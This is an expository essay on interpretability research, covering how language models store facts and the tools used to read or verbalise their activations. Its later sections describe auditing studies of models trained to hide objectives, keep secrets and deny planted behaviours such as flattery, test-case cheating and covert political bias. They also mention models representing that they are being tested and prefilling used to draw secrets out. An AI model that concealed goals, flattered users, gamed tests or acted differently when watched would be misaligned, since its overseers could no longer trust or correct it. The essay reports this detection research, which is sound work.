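Circuit tracing showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin, but not how its weights store the fact that Dallas is in Texas. Such a fact is among the simplest things we could want to read out of a model. Arbitrary facts don't compress, so we can't expect a formula for them, but we could still hope to look them up in the weights, like names in a telephone directory, without querying the model.

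### Feed-forward layers as memories

Researchers have mostly looked for facts in a transformer's blocks of neurons, its feed-forward layers. These typically hold about two-thirds of the weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that each neuron works like one entry in a memory. The weights leading into neuron $i$ are its *key* $k_i$, which determines what activates it. The weights leading out are its *value* $v_i$, which the layer adds to its output in proportion to how well the key matches the input $x$:

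$$y=\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i+b$$

The last term, $b$, is a constant.

They tested this on a 16-layer language model with 65,536 such neurons. Graduate students looked at the 25 pieces of text that most activated each neuron in a random sample of 160. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron in the sample, and 3.6 on average. The patterns were mostly about wording in the lower layers, such as text ending in "substitutes", and more often about subject in the upper layers, such as television shows.

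The values can be read without any input text. Geva and colleagues multiplied each value by the output weights that turn the model's final activations into scores for words, then checked whether the top-scoring word was the one that followed the text that most activated the corresponding key. The words almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but the match rate rose to 3.5 per cent in the upper layers. Chance would give 0.0004 per cent, so keys and values are clearly related, but this method fails for most neurons.

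A single neuron usually doesn't determine a layer's output. A typical input activated 10 to 50 per cent of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any single neuron. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) re-examines these neurons, and the claim in its title fits Cammarata's later argument that neurons are easier to read than most researchers thought. But even if individual neurons are readable, a fact that depends on hundreds of them can still be unreadable.

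### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the layers that matter to a particular fact. Their method, *causal tracing*, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. They run the prompt normally and save all the activations. The model gives "Seattle".
2. They add random noise to the activations for "Space Needle" before the first layer, so that the model loses track of the subject and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
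3. They repeat the noisy run but put back one saved state, from one layer and one position in the text, and see how much of the probability returns.

The effect of a state $h$ on the correct answer $o$ is the difference between the last two runs:

$$\text{effect}(h)=P_{\text{noisy, }h\text{ restored}}(o)-P_{\text{noisy}}(o)$$

Across 1,000 facts in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at layer 15 on the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Restoring the feed-forward layers' contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle feed-forward layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name.

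They then tried to rewrite facts with a method they named ROME. It treats the second weight matrix $W$ of one feed-forward layer as a memory that turns keys into values. Here a key is the pattern of activation across all the layer's neurons, which differs from Geva's picture of one entry for each neuron. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME averages the patterns that "Space Needle" produces after various short texts, which gives a key $k_*$. It then searches for an output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", and changes the weights to

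$$\hat W=W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Multiplying this by $k_*$ cancels the fraction's denominator and leaves exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$ summarises which keys are common in Wikipedia text, and using it keeps the changes to their outputs small. If all directions were equally common, a key at right angles to $k_*$ would get the same output as before. In a test of 10,000 statements, the edited models gave the new answer 99.8 per cent of the time.

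### Why a successful edit doesn't locate a fact

If ROME works by overwriting a stored fact, it should work best in the layer where tracing locates that fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. At layer 6, where this model is usually edited, the tracing effect and the success of the edit had a slightly negative correlation (−0.13). The choice of layer accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

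Nearly every edit at layer 6 succeeds, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with editing methods and goals whose success varied more, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all of them, tracing explained at most another 3.2 per cent of the variation in success.

Their explanation is that a model builds up information about a subject over many layers, so a strong enough change in one layer can override what the others contribute: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." On this view, an edit shows only that a layer *can* supply a fact. Tracing shows which activations carry information about the fact, but those activations may have received it from weights in earlier layers.

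An edit may also insert something narrower than a fact. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) tested edits such as changing the capital of Canada from Ottawa to Rome. The edits did much worse when the test used synonyms or reversed the statement, both in GPT-2 XL and in the newer LLaMA-2 7B. The earlier Eiffel Tower edit failed in a similar way. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) gives another reason to doubt that a fact has one location. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in the country of", several independent mechanisms each add to the score of the right answer.

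These experiments used small models that are now several years old, and later work has mostly taken other approaches. Merullo and colleagues, for example, sorted the weights in bulk, but their edits suppress memorised material broadly rather than isolating individual facts.

Another approach is to build facts into the weights instead of searching for them. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) construct feed-forward layers that hold facts of their choosing. This can show that weights can hold a table in a known format, but not that ordinary training produces the same format. Dugan and colleagues describe the mechanisms behind fact storage as "still unclear".

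### The sports of 1,500 athletes

*Fact Finding*, a series of posts that Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in December 2023, is the most determined attempt to find out how a trained model looks up facts. The team studied one kind of fact in Pythia 2.8B, an open language model: whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. Each prompt gave an example about golf, then a line such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of".

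Athletes suit the purpose because a first name or surname alone is usually not enough to identify them. Many people are called Michael or Jordan, so the model has to combine the two names. From a larger list, the team kept 1,500 athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50 per cent. This threshold should have removed many lucky guesses, but some will have got through, since a model that picks at random among three sports is right a third of the time.

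The team then replaced or removed parts of the model, one after another, to see how little of it the task requires:

| What remains | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The whole model | 100% |
| The sport read off the last part of the name, with a fixed formula in place of the later layers | 98% |
| Also no text before the name, and no attention after the first two layers | up to 94% |
| Also no feed-forward layers after layer 6 | 85% |

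The fixed formula came from the weights. One attention head in layer 16 copies information from the athlete's name to the end of the prompt. The team multiplied that head's weights by the output weights for "baseball", "basketball" and "football" to get a direction in activation space for each sport, without fitting anything to labelled examples. The half of the mechanism that reads the sport once the model has looked it up is therefore well understood.

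The look-up happens in feed-forward layers 2 to 6. For two-token names, the input to these layers is close to the sum of one list of numbers for the first name and another for the surname. By the end of layer 6, the sport is usually readable. These layers contain about 50,000 neurons, with roughly 260 million weights, and the team couldn't explain what the neurons do.

The scale of the search helps explain why. Recording which of three sports each of 1,500 athletes plays takes at most 2,400 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the same five layers could hold about 500 million bits, so the sports would fill about 1/200,000 of that capacity.

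#### Two failed hypotheses

The simplest way to combine two names is with a single neuron. If one input is 1 when the first name is Michael and another is 1 when the surname is Jordan, then

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{Michael}+\text{Jordan}-1)$$

is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith or Keith Jordan. The team's first hypothesis was that many neurons each do this for some set of athletes, and that each produces all the facts about an athlete at once.

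Google DeepMind's tests contradicted the idea that neurons recall facts about a person in a single step, with the same neurons supplying every fact. Cutting the connections between the five layers lowered accuracy, although neurons that work in a single step shouldn't need those connections. The team also ablated neurons one at a time and compared the effects on nine facts about Michael Jordan. If the same neurons supplied all nine, a neuron that mattered for one fact should have mattered for the rest. The effects were even moderately correlated for only two of the facts, the year of his NBA draft and the year of an Olympics.

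A third test measured how far a neuron responds to a combination of names beyond its response to the parts. With $E$ for the average activation, $A$ for "the first name is Michael" and $B$ for "the surname is Jordan", the measure is

$$E(A,B)-E(\text{not }A,B)-E(A,\text{not }B)+E(\text{not }A,\text{not }B)$$

This excess is 1 for the neuron above and 0 for one that only adds up its inputs. Among the neurons that directly affect the answer, the median neuron created only about 23 per cent of its excess itself and received the rest from earlier neurons that had already combined the names.

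The second hypothesis was *hash and lookup*. A sum of name parts is an awkward input because Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan together contain the same parts as Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. A neuron that adds up parts and activates for both basketball players must also activate for at least one of the other two names. The early layers might therefore scramble each name into a unique code for the later layers to look up.

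The sport became steadily easier to read from one scrambling layer to the next, whereas the strict form of this hypothesis predicts that nobody can read it from those layers. The layers also produced larger outputs for known athletes than for unknown combinations of the same names, which pure scrambling would not do. They went 60 to 70 per cent of the way towards breaking up the sum of parts, so a looser version of the hypothesis may be true, but the team found that version almost impossible to test.

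One neuron in layer 5 stood out. It separates baseball players from other athletes with an AUROC of 0.89, and ablating it made the model noticeably worse on baseball players. But on Wikipedia text it also activated for "External" in "External Links". The neuron therefore does only part of the look-up, and labelling it "baseball" would be partly wrong. After six or seven months of full-time work, the team had essentially given up on understanding the mechanism.

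### Explaining a table and reading it

In the fourth post of the series, the team argues that it may have been looking for something that doesn't exist. A *macrofeature* is a property that many examples share, such as a vertical edge in a picture. A *microfeature* picks out one example or a small cluster, such as "is LeBron James". Researchers explain a circuit by finding macrofeatures at its intermediate steps. But if some available macrofeature helped to predict an athlete's sport, the task would not be pure memorisation. The intermediate steps of a pure look-up can therefore contain only irrelevant macrofeatures, such as "the first name is George", and arbitrary mixtures of microfeatures:

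$$3\times\text{(is LeBron James)}+1\times\text{(is Aaron Judge)}+\dots$$

Each neuron is then a table with one number for every athlete, and the network's output is a sum of these tables. According to the post, this means the output can't be explained in meaningful steps, except by writing out the whole table of names and sports.

That exception matters a great deal for microscope AI, because the table is what a reader of facts wants and the argument doesn't rule it out. Producing the table also takes fairly little compute for short names. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs. Running all of them through the five layers would take about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, or less than four hours on a chip that performs 10¹⁴ a second. Names of three tokens would take 50,000 times as long, about 20 years.

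The result would need extensive cleaning, because the formula assigns one of three sports to every pair, including the names of people who don't exist. Known names produce larger outputs, which might help filter out the nonexistent people, but nobody has shown that this separates the two groups well enough. Someone would also have to choose "sport" in advance and repeat the process for teams, birthplaces and every other attribute. Feeding in 2.5 billion names is still querying part of the model, even if it bypasses the layers that turn knowledge into an answer.

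To list the entries without running any names, a researcher would need to know how the weights store them. The argument about macrofeatures doesn't rule this out. No rule predicts the entries in a telephone directory, but they are listed alphabetically, and anyone who knows that can find them all. The fourth post allows for this kind of structure and suggests, as one possibility, that each neuron provides weak, independent evidence about the sport and the network adds it up. The team knew no efficient way to search through such possibilities and doubted that the answer would have much practical use.

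The argument also applies only to pure memorisation. English plurals mostly follow a rule, but a model has to store exceptions such as "children". A researcher may find meaningful features for the rule, so that only the exceptions remain opaque. Similarly, the origin of an athlete's surname may give a weak hint about their sport.

The failure matters more for safety checks than for discovery. People had already written these facts down, but a researcher who doesn't know how the layers store facts can't show that a list of extracted facts is complete.

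### Asking for everything

Language models can also supply the names themselves. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) describes how GPTKB, a knowledge base made entirely from a model's answers, is built. The program starts with one subject, the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and prompts the model for facts about him as triples, in the format (France, capital, Paris). It then has the model pick out the names of people, places and other entities in the answers, asks about each of them, and repeats the process with the new answers. A second phase cleans up the results.

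The first run used GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, and stopped ten steps from the starting point. It collected 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities in 27 hours for $3,500. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated this with the stronger GPT-4.1 and collected 100 million triples for $14,000. By comparison, half a year of work on Pythia's weights did not produce a complete account of how the model stores one attribute of 1,500 people.

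In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) found that the statements collected from GPT-4.1 were significantly less accurate than earlier benchmarks had indicated. They name inconsistency, ambiguity and hallucination as major problems. One likely reason is that benchmarks contain questions someone thought worth asking, while the crawl follows the model's own answers into obscure subjects, where it can go on to ask about a name the model invented.

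The collection is also incomplete. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024), which introduced the method, notes that a better prompt might draw out more, so the results give only a lower bound on what the model knows. Because so many of the statements are false, that lower bound is smaller than the reported number of triples. If every triple were true and worth 10 bits, the collection would contain a billion bits, which a network with only 500 million parameters could store at 2 bits per parameter.

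### Answers that a model can recognise but not produce

Asking can miss a fact even when someone asks exactly the right question. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how much three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters know beyond what their outputs show. They defined knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. For one question, with $S$ as any method of scoring answers, the measure is

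$$K=\frac{\text{number of pairs in which }S(\text{correct})>S(\text{incorrect})}{\text{number of pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer}}$$

They compared two kinds of scoring. External methods use only the model's output probabilities, either of generating the answer or of replying "True" when asked whether it is correct. The internal method uses a linear probe, trained on separate questions, that takes the model's activations as input.

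One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and the model, Gemma 2 9B, gave "BMW" a probability of 76 per cent. The test paired each of two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of four wrong ones, giving eight pairs. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of generating them put the correct answer first in three pairs. Asking the model to check each answer did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

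Across about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, $K$ was on average 40 per cent higher in relative terms for the probe than for the best external method (a score of 0.5 would become 0.7). The gap ranged from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma.

Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question from the model. For 9 per cent of the questions, the model never produced the correct answer, but when the researchers added it to the list, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer. Repeated failure to produce the correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a fact.

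The size of the gap depends partly on how the model is questioned. Asking a model to check an answer always worked better than measuring how readily it generates that answer, and this accounts for much of Llama's small gap. A better external method might narrow the gap further. The study also used only one wording for each question and no larger models, because sampling and grading so many answers takes a lot of computation.

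The practical gain so far is modest. When the models answered directly, they got 21.2 per cent of the questions right on average. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 23.7 per cent. Adding the correct answer wherever the samples lacked it raised accuracy further, to 32 per cent, but that requires already knowing the answer.

A probe can only score answers it is given. For the Volvo bus, the highest-scoring answer, "Volvo Buses", got only 0.465 out of 1, so the probe was much better for comparing answers than for confirming any of them. Extracting an unknown fact from the activations would require a tool that can put it into words, as activation verbalisers are meant to do.

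## Turning internal states into plain language, and tests with planted secrets

The probe in the Volvo example could rank "Volvo Buses" above "BMW" only because someone had put both names on its list. An *activation verbaliser* is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and describes them in plain words, without needing such a list. Its descriptions are easy to read but much harder to verify.

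### Asking questions about activations

The first layer of a language model receives a list of numbers for each token, and later layers pass on lists of activations of the same length. A researcher can therefore replace one token's numbers with activations recorded elsewhere and let the model continue. Methods such as Patchscopes do this with a copy of the model that has had no extra training for the task, and the results are erratic. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a test on activations that a small Qwen3 model had produced while reading documents. When the activations were inserted into a prompt asking for the document's topic, the model answered that the document was empty. When the prompt began like a scientific abstract, the model's continuation contained some information about the topic, but 100 of 500 outputs collapsed into repetition.

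Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a model for the job. Their method, LatentQA, has three steps:

1. A commercial language model writes an instruction that gives an assistant some trait, such as talking like a pirate. It also writes questions about the trait, with the correct answers.
2. The target model processes a conversation under this instruction while a program records its activations.
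3. A copy of the target model receives the activations and one of the questions. Training adjusts the copy to make the correct answer more probable.

In some examples the activations come only from the conversation, so the copy has to infer the instruction from its effects. But a copy trained only on assistants' traits may be poor at reading anything else. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, lists this as an open problem for the method. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* reports a failed attempt to get LatentQA working from its released code and weights.

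Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalisers on a much wider range of questions. The prompt to an oracle gives the number of a layer, a question mark as a placeholder for each set of activations, and a question in ordinary English. After the oracle's second layer, a program adds the recorded activations $v_i$ to the oracle's own activations $h_i$ at each placeholder:

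$$h_i'=h_i+\lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

The fraction keeps the direction of the recorded activations and discards their size, and the factor in front scales them to the size of the oracle's own. One oracle can therefore handle activations from different layers, and even the difference between two models' activations.

The training examples, about a million in all, came from three sources:

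- the LatentQA questions about an assistant's instructions
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive or a statement is true
- passages from which the oracle receives the activations of up to 20 tokens and has to produce up to 20 tokens that came just before or after them

The third task needs no human labels, so any text can supply examples. Training took about 10 hours on one high-end chip for an 8-billion-parameter model, and 90 hours on a somewhat better chip for a 70-billion-parameter model.

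#### Reading facts about invented people

One of the tests is close to what microscope AI requires. Karvonen and colleagues invented 100 people, each with a favourite food, sport and drink and three other attributes, and trained several models on their biographies. They then gave a model only the sentence "My name is [name]", passed its activations to an oracle, and asked the oracle for that person's favourite food. The answer wasn't in the text, so it had to come from the weights.

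Oracles for the three open models got about 14 per cent of the answers right, compared with about 5 per cent for untrained copies. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35 per cent. When asked directly, the open models answered more than 80 per cent of such questions correctly, far more than their oracles did. Gekhman and colleagues, by contrast, had found that their probes recognised answers that the models failed to produce.

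Part of the reason may be that a sentence only introducing Maria Silva is unlikely to make a model recall what she eats, and an oracle can't extract a fact that isn't in the activations. The models' knowledge of the facts also seems to have been fragile, since the same models did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the questions.

#### Recovering the text instead of the thought

The test with invented people addresses an earlier objection to verbalisers, known as *text inversion*. An oracle might reconstruct the target model's input from its activations and then answer as any reader of that text would. A correct answer would then reveal nothing about how the target model had interpreted the text. Training an oracle to produce neighbouring tokens could encourage this. In the first test with invented people, LatentQA verbalisers beat random guessing by a margin small enough to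 be chance. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still names text inversion as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate, and proposes better training conversations, activations from several layers at once and a stronger injection.

Oracles also produce guesses. Karvonen and colleagues didn't train theirs to express uncertainty, and the oracles often gave wrong answers without any sign of doubt. In a later experiment at Anthropic, rewording a question changed scores by as much as 10 per cent. One oracle explained an answer about bypassing electronic locks with a made-up story about memorable brand names.

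Training can also give an oracle blind spots. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles trained on the activations of models that were keeping a word secret. The oracles became "anti-readers" of that word, so their failure to report it was no evidence that it was absent from the activations. An oracle is also a neural network itself, and nobody can follow how it gets from the activations to its answer.

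### Text that has to rebuild the activations

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a way to train a verbaliser without knowing the right answers. A *natural language autoencoder* consists of two models. The verbaliser turns activations $h$ into a text $z$, and a second model, the *reconstructor*, has to rebuild the activations from the text alone. Training reduces the average reconstruction error:

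$$\text{loss}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2$$

Here $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. A sparse autoencoder works on the same principle, but passes the information through a list of numbered features instead of a paragraph of English.

The training has two stages. In the first, Claude Opus 4.5 writes summaries of many passages, each listing what a language model would need to keep track of to predict the next word. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the activations at the end of each passage, and the reconstructor learns to recover the activations from the summaries. After this stage, the reconstructions explain 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations.

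In the second stage, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activations, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activations from each one. Training makes the verbaliser more likely to write the descriptions that led to smaller errors, and it also improves the reconstructor. By the end, the descriptions explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations.

#### How much the text compresses

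The reconstruction error can be used to estimate how many bits a description saves. Gemma 3 27B, one of the open models in the study, passes 5,376 activations from layer to layer, and the autoencoder explained 71 per cent of their variance. If the remaining error behaves like evenly spread noise, the description saves about 4,800 bits. It is about 500 tokens long, which in ordinary English would take some 2,000 to 2,500 bits, or about half of what it saves. This estimate is as crude as the one for dictionaries.

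It also leaves out the reconstructor, which is needed to turn the text back into activations. For the Claude models, the reconstructor is a copy of the first two-thirds of the target model. The paragraph can be short because the reconstructor already associates so much with a phrase such as "Korean historical records" that it can restore a great deal from it.

Two models that train together could also develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. But the training objective doesn't require readable text. In early runs without the first stage, some descriptions became gibberish even as the reconstructions improved. The summaries and a penalty for moving too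 far from the starting point keep the text readable.

#### A discovery nobody had asked about

Unlike an oracle, a natural language autoencoder doesn't need a question, because it describes whatever helps to rebuild the activations. This proved useful when early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

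Editing a description can also change what the model does. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to plan the rhyme "rabbit" before starting the second line of a couplet, as Claude 3.5 Haiku had done with the same couplet. In the description at the line break, the researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They rebuilt activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's own activations. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the edit worked only about half the time. This is better evidence than a plausible description alone, because editing the description changed the output in a predictable way.

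#### Invented detail

The descriptions contain many false statements. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. The error rate stayed roughly level throughout training. Statements about the general theme were correct more often than names or quotations, and statements that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

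The reconstructor provides a partial check on a description's accuracy. Deleting a true statement usually increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too unreliable for judging whether any single statement was true.

The claims people want from descriptions of a model's internal states are about its reasoning, but unlike claims about the input, these can't be checked against anything. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions referred to being tested on 26 per cent of problems from a coding benchmark and in less than 1 per cent of real conversations. No one can look up what the model represented in each case, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could only show that the figure changed as they expected. It fell or stayed level when they made the tests more realistic, and it rose when they added a direction associated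 with being tested to the activations.

The method also produces too much text to read in full. Descriptions of every token in a 10,000-token conversation would total about 5 million tokens, and a fast reader would need about 250 hours to read them. Researchers therefore pick a few tokens to look at, or have another model search the descriptions.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) describes a tool that puts activations into words without training a second model to do so. It builds on the *logit lens*, which multiplies a middle layer's activations by the model's output weights, as if that layer were the last, to get a score for every word in the vocabulary. The logit lens works fairly well near the end of a model but badly in earlier layers, which represent things differently.

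The *Jacobian lens* corrects for the difference. Suppose someone changes the activations at layer $\ell$ very slightly. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activations, both at the same token and at later ones. For small changes, a table of numbers called a Jacobian gives the size of each effect. Gurnee and colleagues computed this table for many positions in a thousand passages of text and took the average:

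$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

Here $t$ is the position of the change and $t'$ the position of the effect. To read a set of activations $h_\ell$, they multiply it by this table and then by the output weights $W_U$:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The function norm rescales the activations, as the model does before its output, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The words at the top of the list are the ones the activations tend to make the model say, now or later, averaged over many contexts. The averaging removes most cases where a direction promotes a word for reasons peculiar to a single text.

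In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither number appeared in the output. In another example, the lens showed a protein's biological function when the model had received only the protein's sequence.

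#### What the J-space leaves out

Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction in the activations of a given layer. Gurnee and colleagues define the *J-space* as all the activations that can be made by adding together positive amounts of a few of these directions, typically no more than 25. The part of the activations that lies in the J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of their variance.

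The J-space part of a representation is small but has a large influence on what the model can report. The researchers asked Claude to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the representation of its choice for that of another item. Swapping only the J-space part moved the new item into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped only the rest, which made up about 93 per cent of the representation's variance.

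These figures measure variance, not knowledge, so they don't mean that the lens misses 90 per cent of what a model has learned. But the lens does seem to miss a good deal, because Claude could still recall simple facts, speak fluently and use correct grammar when researchers at Anthropic prevented it from using its J-space. The lens is therefore better suited to reading the intermediate results of reasoning than the stored facts and rules of language that Olah hoped to read out of a translation network.

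The basic version also covers only concepts that a single token can express, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Its advantage over a verbaliser is that it can't make up an explanation, since it only performs a multiplication and ranks tokens. The reader has to interpret the result, and a list such as "fake" and "fictional" is open to many interpretations.

All these tools read activations and not weights, so they miss any knowledge that the chosen input doesn't call up.

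### Searching for a hidden objective

Researchers can test such tools on models in which they have planted a secret. In March 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four succeeded.

Anthropic later tested natural language autoencoders on a version based on Claude Haiku 3.5. This model was first trained on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study of *reward models*, the models that score answers during training. The documents said that all reward models share 52 odd preferences, such as adding chocolate to recipes and not advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal this. An investigator wins by finding that these behaviors have a common cause, which is that the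 model does what it expects reward models to score highly.

In the 2026 tests, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did the investigating. It could question the target and use various tools:

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Natural language autoencoder, no access to training data | 12–15% |
| Other tools, no access to training data | under 3% |

One of the other tools, a sparse autoencoder, had a feature for chocolate in recipes but apparently none for the idea of exploiting a reward model. In earlier work, sparse autoencoders had helped investigators when the autoencoders were trained on data that included the planted documents. They may have served mainly as a way to search those documents.

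Searching the training data directly was even more effective. When the investigator could search only the early training text, it often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost at once. The autoencoder added nothing in that case. The autoencoder did help when the investigator could search all the training data, because the investigator then tended to look in the later stages, where the study doesn't appear.

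The verbaliser may also have drawn on its own knowledge. It began as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained the Oxford study, and a hint of chocolate in the activations might have been enough to make it mention the study. But a verbaliser set up in the same way and trained on a later layer mentioned particular preferences but not reward models, which suggests that prior knowledge isn't the whole explanation. The choice of layer therefore matters a great deal, and an investigator who doesn't know the secret can't tell in advance which layer to read.

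### Secret words, genders and instructions

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, planted simpler secrets. One kind of model gives hints about a word, such as "gold", but never says it. Another gives advice suited to a man or to a woman while denying that it knows the user's gender. A third follows an extra instruction written in base64 in the prompt but refuses to reveal it.

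A smaller language model acted as the investigator. It was told what kind of secret to look for and had one guess at the word or the gender, or five at the instruction. In the harder version of the test, the secret-keeping model had just been asked directly to reveal its secret and had usually refused. The investigator then got extra material from one of several tools.

The most effective tools used the model's text output rather than its internal states. In *prefilling*, the researchers wrote the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is", and the model continued it. In a related method, they had the model write the user's next message. Both succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time for the gender and the coded instruction. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens generally improved on the investigator's unaided guesses, but by less.

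Nearly every tool failed to recover the secret words. The researchers suggest that a model can refuse a request without retrieving its secret, in which case the activations would not contain it. The tools did better when the model was answering ordinary questions and had to use what it had learned. This fits the results on the invented people and their favourite foods, where the prompt also did not require the fact.

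Karvonen and colleagues tried their oracles on the same kinds of model:

| Secret | Activation oracle | Best earlier tool that looks inside |
|---|---|---|
| Word | 21% | 4% |
| Coded instruction | 59% | 52% |

The oracles also did better than the earlier internal tools on the user's gender. They matched or beat the best questioning method on two of the three secrets. The exception was evidently the coded instruction, since prefilling had revealed it more than 90 per cent of the time.

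### Fifty-six models with something to hide

*AuditBench*, from February 2026, is a much broader test. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. One version flatters every user, one secretly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and one is sceptical of laws that regulate AI. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with documents that describe it or conversations that demonstrate it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a milder or a stricter method, which gave 56 models.

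Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses per attempt. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right. The baseline was ordinary chat:

| Added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
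| Any of these three without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Pushing the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the answers. Without this helper, the investigator often didn't use the technique, or used it badly. Pushing the activations towards honesty did harm because models reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed the false leads.

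Internal tools helped on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. The average success rate there rose from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, and activation oracles were among the best tools. On models with the stricter training, internal tools lowered the success rate by about 3.5 points on average. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and then had the stricter training, no tool of any kind improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

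Plain chat exposed the scepticism about AI laws in one of 16 attempts on an easy version of that model, compared with 8 when the investigator used a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with assisted prefilling. Another model cheats on programming tasks by writing answers that fit only the test cases. There, the sparse autoencoder showed features for programming problems, but the investigator still asked general questions about puzzles and didn't form the right hypothesis. Sheshadri and colleagues think that this gap between having a relevant clue and using it may narrow as investigators become more capable. Their benchmark also predates natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens, so it may understate what internal tools can now do.

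### Whether planted knowledge is easier to find

Most planted secrets come from a short burst of training on one subject, added after the model is otherwise finished. This tends to leave a strong trace in the activations, even on unrelated text. Cywiński and colleagues encountered this problem in an early draft, where tools that read the model's internal states did unrealistically well on the secret words. When they mixed ten times as much unrelated conversation into the training data, the tools' advantage largely disappeared.

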